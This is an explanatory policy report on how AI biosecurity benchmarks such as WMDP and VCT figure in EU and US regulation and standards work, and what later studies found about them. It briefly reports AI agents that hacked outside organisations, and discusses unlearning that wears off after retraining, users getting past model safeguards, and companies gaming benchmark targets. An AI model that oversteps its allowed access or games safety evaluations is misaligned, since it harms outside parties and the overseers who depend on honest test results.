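SecureBio (2026) says its part includes "integrating established evaluations like their Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's assessment framework". It will also develop new biological tests, check the quality of evaluations, and measure how human experts perform. The Virology Capabilities Test doesn't quite fit the tender's description of existing evaluations as publicly available, because access to it is restricted.

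Of the official uses of the three benchmarks, this one could matter most to developers because the tender connects the work to the AI Office's powers to monitor compliance, evaluate models, and request safeguards or restrictions on a model's availability. UK AISI can tell a company that its model did worryingly well on a biology test, but the AI Office could use a similar result as grounds for action.

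The contract still doesn't make VCT a legal requirement. SecureBio's announcement describes planned work and doesn't specify what score would cause concern or how much weight the Office would give the test. VCT could become a formal reference point if the AI Office adopted the thresholds the contractors develop and judged companies by them. The tender treats the new evaluations as private, so companies might not know exactly which questions to prepare for.

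Contractors would also contribute to both the tests and their quality standards. SecureBio is to help with quality assurance and provide its own benchmark, which the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum supported.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after providers' duties did. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher limit applies, which for a large company is the percentage. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

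The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people just before the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Ready-made tests such as VCT would be useful to a unit this small, whatever their formal status.

On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which requires evaluations. Mätzler also reports that the Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

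The best-known cases so far concern AI agents, not weapons. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). These cases may show how far the Act reaches, but they won't show what the Office thinks of a biology benchmark.

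The AI Office has meanwhile paid much attention to who carries out evaluations. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a plan to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's report on the meeting, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, followed in October. A high score would be a kind of official approval for an evaluator, but SecureBio or a similar group might earn one without the Office approving its tests.

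The Office is also considering evaluators who work inside AI companies for long periods, with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to an online workshop on this in January 2027. Embedded evaluators could look at internal models, training data and incident records, which a question set cannot cover. If the Office preferred this approach, benchmark scores might matter less in its decisions.

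### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

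SB 53 doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices." If most large developers used VCT and said so, a lawyer could argue that it had become one. Developers still wouldn't have to run it, because their duty is to describe their approach to such practices. Wide use would probably strengthen a benchmark's legal standing more under SB 53 than under the EU Code, which expects evaluations to go beyond what the industry already accepts.

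The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, where the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. VCT compares models with experts, but it tests ordinary virology, so an expert-level score doesn't establish that a model can give expert-level help with a weapon.

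Under SB 53, a benchmark gains legal weight mainly when a company commits to it in its published framework. xAI's framework named both VCT and WMDP in 2025. If a developer covered by the law makes such a commitment and then doesn't run the benchmark, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can change its framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. A cautious company might therefore describe its tests more vaguely, which would leave the public with less information.

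Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They do not have to report a score on any particular test. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that reported a reassuring benchmark score and hid a worrying one could violate the law even though it requires neither test.

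As New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, the RAISE Act would have required developers to record specific tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure. That requirement would have been easier to meet with WMDP than with VCT. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and amendments in 2026 brought it much closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it now relies on published frameworks and general references to standards and best practices.

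US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a stricter approach in their bill, S. 2938. It would set up a Department of Energy programme offering "standardized and classified testing" and bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part.

Like S. 3952, the Senate bill on NIST standards, S. 2938 could create demand for the nonprofits' expertise, but it might create little for their existing benchmarks. Officials with access to classified information could write questions closer to real weapons work than any in WMDP or VCT. A public score would then matter less than a government result, even though nobody outside the government could check that result.

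## What would review by a standards body involve, and is any under way?

A standards body would examine a benchmark through an open process in which AI companies, scientists, critics and officials could raise objections. Experts have checked WMDP, VCT and LAB-Bench, but none of the three has had this kind of review. The main standards projects on AI testing mostly concern how to run and report tests in general, and none aims to adopt any of these three benchmarks. The resulting standards could still matter a great deal, because the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both refer to standards without naming a test.

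### What makes a process a standards process

US federal agencies follow Circular A-119, a set of instructions on standards from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB (2016) counts test methods as standards, so a benchmark could become one. To produce a voluntary consensus standard, a body needs a process with five features:

- **Openness:** Anyone with an interest can take part on equal terms and can see how the process works.
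- **Balance:** Many kinds of participant have a real say, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- **Due process:** The body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows time to study drafts, lets participants see each other's objections and resolves conflicts fairly.
- **Appeals:** Someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- **Consensus:** The participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fairly considering objections.

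In a standards process, a virologist who thought a VCT answer was wrong could object to the draft, and the committee would have to consider the objection. A later appeal would concern procedure, such as whether the committee had ignored the objection, and would not decide who was right about the virology.

In 2000, a World Trade Organization committee agreed on six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. The first three largely repeat the American criteria. Effectiveness and relevance would require a body to revise or withdraw a benchmark that no longer separated dangerous models from safe ones. Coherence means avoiding overlap with other standards, which would be hard in virology because SecureBio alone has several sets of questions with different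 human baselines.

An organisation doesn't meet these five criteria just by calling itself a standards body. Competition Policy International (2019) describes a lawsuit against AMTSO, a group that sets standards for testing anti-malware software. US law protects genuine standards bodies from the strictest form of antitrust liability, and AMTSO claimed that protection. The Department of Justice argued that the court should not dismiss the claims at that stage, because it was still unclear whether AMTSO's procedures met the criteria. A group of AI companies that agreed on a biology benchmark among themselves could face the same question, especially about balance.

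### How a private document gains legal force

In the United States, a federal agency can write a rule that requires companies to follow a document published by someone else, which is called incorporation by reference. The agency names the document and the edition, and the Office of the Federal Register has to approve. The document then binds companies as if its full text were in the rule.

If a rule required developers to run "VCT, April 2025 edition" and SecureBio later replaced leaked questions, the rule would still specify the old edition until the agency amended it. Access would be another difficulty, because an incorporated document must by statute be "reasonably available" to the people the rule affects. OMB suggests that agencies consider the document's cost and whether the publisher will let people read it online for free during the comment period. SecureBio could supply VCT to every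 AI developer, but members of the public could not read the questions before commenting on the rule. However, OMB says the lack of one such factor should not by itself rule out a standard.

An agency would not need a consensus standard. OMB tells agencies to prefer consensus standards to government-written ones, but allows exceptions where a consensus standard would be impractical. In that case, agencies should consider other standards that meet their needs and are "widely utilized in the marketplace". If no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may use a standard from another source. A de facto standard such as VCT could therefore enter US regulation without going through a standards body, although the agency would normally have to propose the rule and take public comments.

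OMB also expects "primarily empirical" methods of measurement or testing to need less scrutiny than standards that rest on less objective factors. People choose a benchmark's questions, and any score that triggered safeguards would reflect a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. But because software computes the score, an official might treat the benchmark as purely empirical and check it too little.

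The European Union uses harmonised standards, which work differently:

1. The European Commission asks one of the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, to write a standard.
2. A technical committee drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission checks the result against its request and publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
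4. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers.

A standard that named VCT would be voluntary, but most developers would probably run the test anyway, because that would be the easiest way to defend themselves.

### The reviews the three benchmarks have had

The builders of all three benchmarks took quality seriously. They decided for themselves, however, who would take part and which objections to accept.

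| | WMDP | VCT | LAB-Bench | Standards process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-writers | Academics and technical consultants | Virologists recruited by SecureBio | FutureHouse | A committee open to interested parties |
| Validation | At least two experts from different organisations per question | Double-blind expert review, and removal of questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web | Comparison with human experts | Review of drafts, with access to others' objections |
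| Academic peer review | Yes, for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning | First released as a preprint | First released as a preprint | Not required |
| Funders and partners | Partners include SecureBio and Scale AI | Support from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Built in-house | No single interest may dominate |
| Final say on objections | The builders | The builders | The builders | The committee, with appeals on procedure |

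Having experts write the questions prevents many factual mistakes and makes the questions realistic. It is less likely to reveal a mistake that most of the field shares, or a topic that none of the recruited experts works on. Validation can catch questions that are ambiguous or too easy. For example, SecureBio's web-search check removes questions that test only the ability to find a published answer. But checking individual questions would not show whether scores on the whole set predict the ability to help with a weapon.

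Academic reviewers look at the method, the statistics and whether the conclusions follow. They seldom have time to check thousands of answers, and they usually stop once the paper is published. A funder can check that the team did what it promised and handled sensitive material safely, but it may be less eager to discover that the test it paid for doesn't work. The fund that supported VCT belongs to a forum whose members are the companies whose models the test measures.

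A standards committee would probably be best at settling details that the benchmark builders left open, such as the scoring method and the definition of an expert. It would also have to plan for revisions. It could still agree on a poor proxy for danger, since consensus shows only that participants accept the test. If most members lacked clearance to see classified evidence about weapons, they might have no better grounds than SecureBio for linking a score to an attack.

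Secret test questions would make an open review harder. A committee could examine WMDP in public, but it could not circulate VCT's questions to every interested party without ruining the test. For VCT, it might publish the method, the scoring rules and some harmless sample questions, and have a small group with access check the rest. The review would then be less open, and participants would need to trust that group.

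### NIST's guidance on running benchmarks

NIST has come closest to official guidance on benchmarks in NIST AI 800-2, a draft released on 30 January 2026 and separate from its misuse guidelines, AI 800-1. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST's announcement of the draft, describes voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft covers language models and AI agents in general. It gives advice on methods and does not set a biology test.

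Some of the advice would nevertheless change how developers report hazardous-knowledge benchmarks. Evaluators should state whether a benchmark measures their goal directly or serves as a proxy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. A company that ran VCT would have to say it had measured troubleshooting in ordinary virology as a proxy for help with weapons. NIST also wants evaluators to record their settings, look for bugs, calculate uncertainty and qualify their claims. The sentence "o3 outperforms 94% of virologists" would need at least a note on who the virologists were and which questions they answered.

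In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and they ran each task five times because the same AI agent often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next.

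Repeated runs matter for misuse too. Suppose model A always answers the same half of a benchmark's questions correctly, while model B has a 50% chance on every question, so both average 50%. Someone who asked each question five times would get at least one correct answer from model A on 50% of the questions, but from model B on about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). A single average score doesn't show this difference, which a determined attacker could exploit. The attacker would still have to recognise the correct answer, which a beginner might not manage.

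The Princeton researchers also found that errors in a benchmark's answer key distort measures of reliability. An AI agent that is rightly confident in its answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, the agents almost always appeared better at predicting their own success. The researchers support NIST's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts of test runs, which let others check how the model reached its answer. For VCT, however, a full transcript would reveal the questions and perhaps useful virology advice, so NIST's advice on openness will need exceptions in biology.

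AI 800-2 would not be a voluntary consensus standard even in final form. The process was fairly open, since anyone could send comments until 31 March 2026, but NIST did not plan to publish them. Participants therefore couldn't count on having the access to each other's objections that Circular A-119 requires as part of due process. NIST alone also decides what to change. NIST's news list showed no final version in early December 2026.

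The centre that wrote the draft has since changed its name from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 24 November 2026 it released another draft, on uplift studies. NIST SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI means super intelligence), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Shared methods for uplift studies could eventually help researchers check whether benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model's help.

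NIST has also drafted a method, NIST AI 200-2, for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. NIST says comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. Under the method, evaluators state what they want to know before they choose what to measure. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the draft includes a warning that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. A legal limit on WMDP scores, for example, would reward developers for training their models to fail that kind of question.

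### From NIST to ISO/IEC

NIST has a separate route for turning its work into formal standards, called the "zero drafts" project. NIST collects comments, writes a preliminary standard and hands the text to a standards organisation. In the NIST presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz calls this "pre-standardization". One of the two pilot topics is AI testing.

The text on testing would go first to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in international work on AI standards. INCITS/AI could then propose it to SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both committees would have to take up the proposal. From then on, NIST would have no more influence than an ordinary contributor, according to its *Outline* (2025).

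NIST plans to produce a general framework this way, rather than standardise any particular test, because it considers the field too fast-moving for anything more specific. The framework would define terms such as validity and reliability and help organisations choose suitable methods. NIST also warns that some objectives can't be turned into testable criteria, and that evaluation results are valid only for a time. Both warnings apply to biology, where "could help someone make a weapon" is hard to define as a test and a good proxy for one generation of models may be too easy for the next.

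The project has moved slowly. According to NIST, testing was still at the outline stage as of 30 July 2026, while the other pilot topic, public documentation of models and data, had reached a full draft. Several rounds of comments and the whole ISO/IEC process were still to come.

ISO and IEC published guidelines on testing AI-based systems in 2020. SC 42 has since been developing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, with an overview published in 2025 and a part planned on red-teaming. These documents cover methods that apply in many fields. Someone could use their vocabulary to describe VCT, but the documents don't contain virology questions or a pass mark.

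### European work and AILuminate

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. It is writing standards that the Commission requested for "high-risk" AI systems, the AI Act's term for uses such as hiring, education and medical devices. The standards cover topics including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. Delays to the standards were one reason the EU decided to postpone the high-risk rules.

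JTC 21's work for that request does not cover the evaluation of general-purpose models for weapons risk, although the AI Act allows harmonised standards for such models. Vanschoren, in the study for the Commission's science service, recommends that regulators take an active part in defining and overseeing safety benchmarks. The study calls for standard procedures and strong measures against gaming, because companies could otherwise manipulate their results or produce scores that nobody can compare. It also notes a recommendation to update general capability tests every six months, which is far faster than most standards committees work.

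AILuminate is the existing safety test most likely to become a standard, because the consortium behind it, MLCommons, already runs widely used tests of computing speed. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including chemical and biological weapons, and uses both public and private prompts. Vanschoren treats it as a promising framework but does not report that any standards body has adopted it. AILuminate could not replace VCT or WMDP even if one did, because it tests how a model responds to dangerous requests rather than measuring its hazardous knowledge.

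Consortia can also struggle to meet the five criteria, because paying members often have more influence than outsiders. MLCommons could address this by submitting AILuminate to an established standards body, though it would give up some control over the test.

### Government tests outside the standards process

One government-backed test does concern weapons-related science. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI under a research agreement. Experts selected the questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions are realistic requests with both good and bad uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually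 answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use.

DualChem partly fills a gap, since WMDP is the only one of the three nonprofit benchmarks with chemistry questions. Scale, which also helped to build WMDP, keeps the DualChem data private so that models can't learn the answers. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry and that the company could repeat the process in other fields. The process resembles the expert review behind WMDP and VCT, with a government partner added, but one company and one agency working under a contract do not provide balance or a right of appeal.

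In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework uses a nonprofit benchmark.

NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation programme could be a model for keeping test material secret while letting more people take part. In a July road map, NIST (2026) offers to run volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment, with common metrics and scoring. ExecutiveGov reports that the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet test for weapons risk. A similar arrangement could let a standards committee agree on the rules for a virology test while NIST kept the questions secret.

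Governments also coordinate their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Kenya, Japan and the EU. The network completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how to run automated evaluations but excludes how to build tests and interpret results (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). Hazardous-knowledge benchmarks most need agreement on those two excluded subjects.

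| Project | Latest known stage | Methods or a particular test | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, comments closed March 2026 | Methods for automated benchmarks | General guidance |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Draft, comments open until February 2027 | Methods for uplift studies | No particular field in the title |
| NIST zero draft on testing | Outline, July 2026 | General framework | Not a specific subject |
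| ISO/IEC 42119 | Overview published in 2025, other parts in development | Methods | Not a specific subject |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Drafting standards for high-risk systems | Requirements and methods | Not weapons risk |
| AILuminate | In use, published by MLCommons | A particular test | One hazard category includes biological weapons |
| DualChem | Released October 2026 | A particular test | Chemistry |
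| International network's guide | Completed July 2026 | Methods | General guidance |

### How gene-synthesis screening became a standard

Private rules in biosecurity have gained official status before. Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to order part of a dangerous pathogen. The companies began screening sequences and customers before any law required it.

| Date | Step | Who took part | What changed |
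|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Harmonized Screening Protocol | Five companies in the new International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Competitors agreed on common checks |
| October 2010 | US guidance on screening double-stranded DNA | The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), other agencies and public commenters | Government recommended screening to all suppliers, including those outside the consortium |
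| October 2023 | Revised US guidance | HHS, with further public comment | Advice extended to more kinds of genetic material, to customers and to makers of benchtop synthesis machines |
| March 2024 | ISO 20688-2 | An ISO biotechnology committee of national delegations | Biosecurity became part of an international standard for making synthetic genes |
| April 2024 | White House screening framework | Federal science officials and agencies | Federal research funding became a way to enforce screening |

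The five founding companies, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies, estimated that they had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Their protocol committed them to compare every ordered gene with a database of regulated pathogens, check the customer's identity and keep records. The protocol was an industry agreement in the terms of Circular A-119. The consortium could act quickly because it did not have to satisfy academics, customers or smaller competitors.

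HHS published its own draft guidance later the same month, so officials had been working on the problem at the same time as the companies. The public could comment on the draft before HHS issued the final version in 2010. HHS recommended that suppliers check DNA orders at least 200 base pairs long and contact the government about any concerns they could not resolve. The guidance remained voluntary, so suppliers that ignored it could undercut those that paid for screening.

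In 2023, HHS broadened the guidance and called for a move to screening sequences as short as 50 units, since a customer could try to avoid detection by ordering small pieces. ISO 20688-2 followed in 2024, more than 14 years after the companies' protocol. The standard mainly concerns the production and quality of synthetic genes, but it also has requirements on biosafety and biosecurity. A supplier can ask an outside auditor to check whether it meets these requirements, and a buyer in another country can cite them in a contract.

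The standard did not itself make screening compulsory. In the United States, the pressure to screen came from conditions on research funding, first in the April 2024 framework and then in the November 2026 policy, which directs funding recipients to buy from certified suppliers. Similarly, a government that bought AI services only from developers with a particular evaluation could put strong pressure on developers to use it without passing a law.

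The history of gene synthesis supports the idea that private groups can start a useful standard, but the gene-synthesis companies were writing screening rules for their own conduct, and they controlled the product that could cause harm. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety write benchmarks for other companies' products. This makes them more independent, but they cannot put their own tests into practice across the industry the way the five gene-synthesis companies did with their screening rules.

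Screeners also had an official list to start from, because governments had already decided which pathogens and toxins to regulate. A match with one of them therefore had a clear meaning. No government has published a list of the virology skills that make an AI model dangerous, or the VCT score at which the danger begins. A standards committee would have to decide both itself or ask a government to do so.

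Inspectors can check screening fairly directly by placing a test order, with permission and suitable precautions, and seeing whether the supplier notices. Nobody could safely run the equivalent check on a benchmark. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had run VCT correctly without knowing whether the result was a good guide to the risk.

The biggest difference may be how quickly benchmarks go out of date. The purpose of screening stayed much the same from 2009 to 2024, and the companies could improve their databases over that time. OpenAI's o3 already outscored most of the virologists when SecureBio released VCT. If a committee had started work on the test that day and taken only three years, it would finish in 2028 with a benchmark that was too easy for leading models. It would have a better chance of producing something useful if it standardised how to write, protect, check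 and replace questions, rather than the questions themselves.

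## What has later scrutiny found in the benchmarks that officials cite?

An official who cites a benchmark as a sign that AI could help someone make a weapon assumes that a high-scoring model has the knowledge the questions ask for, and that a person could use that knowledge successfully in a laboratory. Researchers have since found that WMDP's biology scores overstate what some models know, because many of the questions give away their answers. In the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI models completed the main tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet. That trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and its models are now out of date.

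### Shortcuts in WMDP's biology questions

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would stay ignorant of dangerous biology if its developer removed the relevant text from its training data. The ten authors work at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and UK AISI. They trained several small models, some on filtered data, and needed a reliable way to compare what the models had learned. WMDP was the obvious choice, but someone could score 46% on its biology questions by always choosing the longest of the four answers, against 25% for random guessing.

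The team looked for the questions responsible in this way:

1. They gave three existing language models the four answer choices for each question but not the question itself.
2. The models still picked the right answer 55%, 51% and 50% of the time.
3. The team classed a question as a shortcut question if all three models got it right. There were 405 of these among the 1,273 biology questions, or 32%.
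4. They removed the 405 and kept the other 868 as a corrected set, which they call WMDP-Bio Robust.

If the three models had guessed at random, they would all have been right on only about 20 questions. At least one of the models, Llama 3.3, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended three months before WMDP came out.

An invented question about violins shows how a shortcut works. Why do violinists rub rosin on the bow?

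- A. To clean it.
- B. To make the hair shine.
- C. To increase friction, so that the hair repeatedly grips the string and lets it go.
- D. To keep insects away.

Someone who knew nothing about violins might choose C, even without seeing the question, because it is the longest answer and the only one that describes a mechanism. Question-writers can easily create this pattern because a correct answer often needs qualifications that a wrong one doesn't.

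Suppose that 32 questions in a 100-question test contain a giveaway like this, and that a model with no knowledge of the subject always uses it. The model gets those 32 right and correctly guesses a quarter of the other 68, which is 17 more. It scores 49%, and an official who allowed only for ordinary guessing would conclude that it had learned about a third of the material.

| Share of the material the model knows | Score with no shortcut questions | Score with 32 shortcut questions |
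|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 49% |
| Half | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Shortcuts inflate scores most for models with little knowledge of the subject. Real models don't exploit every shortcut, but O'Brien and colleagues found the same pattern in the models they trained.

| Model | All biology questions | Shortcut questions | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | 53% | 73% | 43% |
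| Trained with the weaker filter | 41% | 57% | 34% |
| Trained with the stronger filter | 40% | 49% | 35% |

The 405 questions may not all be badly written, because a model that knows some biology can sometimes recognise the one true statement among four without seeing the question. Part of its success may therefore reflect knowledge, but the 46% from choosing the longest answer can't be explained this way, since that method requires no biology.

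O'Brien and colleagues also made a second, stricter version with 1,076 questions, which does not present the answer choices side by side. The model rates how likely each answer is to follow the question, and the highest-rated answer counts as its choice. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

Shortcuts do limited harm when WMDP is used as a cheap first test, as NIST once suggested. They cause false alarms, which send a harmless model on to more expensive tests, but they don't hide a dangerous one. They matter more when a developer offers a low score as evidence that unlearning worked. The WMDP builders' own unlearning method brought Zephyr-7B down to 29.3% on the biology questions, well below what a model could earn by always choosing the longest answer. This suggests that the method disrupted how the model handles questions of this kind, in addition to removing knowledge.

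Such disruption can be temporary. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking, which also disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Its effect quickly wore off when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. Even the filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A low WMDP score on a model that anyone can download and modify therefore applies only to the model as tested, without further training or access to reference material.

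### The laboratory trial of beginners

When VCT came out, AI Frontiers warned that public AI systems risked "turning amateurs into capable threat actors". VCT could not test that warning, because no amateurs took part. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial with novices in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 18 February 2026. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

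Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in biology. For each task, they got a goal but no procedure and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

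The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, which resembles building a virus from its genetic code.

The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and included o3. Active Site chose them partly for their scores on VCT and ProtocolQA, and they ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial was therefore close to a direct test of what those scores predict for beginners.

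| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Kept cells alive, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells alive, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core sequence, the main outcome, could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but only the cell-culture result among participants who attended regularly was statistically significant. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and at all but one of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

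Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates with and without models, but their trial does not rule out an effect. They had planned for rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On the core sequence, the results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

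The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that a beginner with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. An official could fairly conclude that mid-2025 models probably helped beginners a little and probably didn't triple their chances at a typical task. The trial did not test acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory, or combining the steps into one project.

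Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how much AI models help beginners because experts write the questions. An expert gives the model the relevant details in the right terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Four in ten participants who had access to models never uploaded a picture, although about two thirds of VCT's questions include one. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, whereas UK AISI had found in unpublished studies that heavier users did better.

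The result surprised people who had followed the benchmarks. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core sequence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that these forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts.

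One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), says that several forecasters also lowered their estimates somewhat. The author warns against treating the trial as conclusive, because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. The author recommends running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores are still meaningful, and using benchmarks for the models released in between.

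A trial does not necessarily cost more than a benchmark. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But a benchmark takes hours to run on a new model, while the trial took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out during that time.

### Larger effects on a screen

The strongest evidence of a large effect comes from the study by Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio, also published in February 2026. Participants worked only on a computer. The headline figure, that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them.

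| Test | Beginners with AI models | Beginners with internet only | Experts with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Lower | 32.5% |
| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | 58.2% | No baseline |

With access to chatbots, people from fields such as English and philosophy outscored virologists on VCT. This study and the laboratory trial used models from the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why one found a large effect and the other didn't. The kind of task is a more likely explanation, because a beginner in a laboratory has to carry out the model's advice. On a written test the beginner can copy the model's answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

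The study also has weaknesses. Only ten people took the written tests, alternating between working with and without models, and they knew which condition they were in. Most of the tests were SecureBio's, so a flaw in how SecureBio writes questions could affect the study as well as the original VCT result. In Long-Form Virology, the exception in the table, participants in both groups received the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. This suggests that much of the models' value lay in finding the right information, though the result is less certain because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

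Almost 90% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. A benchmark score doesn't measure how easily users can do this, which matters for policy because a model with extensive knowledge that reliably refuses to share it poses less risk.

### SecureBio's replies

SecureBio has not accepted that the laboratory trial shows a lasting barrier. Its staff and researchers from RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue that the models themselves made many of the mistakes.

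One task that later came under scrutiny was assembling DNA. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, a problem that a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. On those figures, the main problem appears to be poor manual skill.

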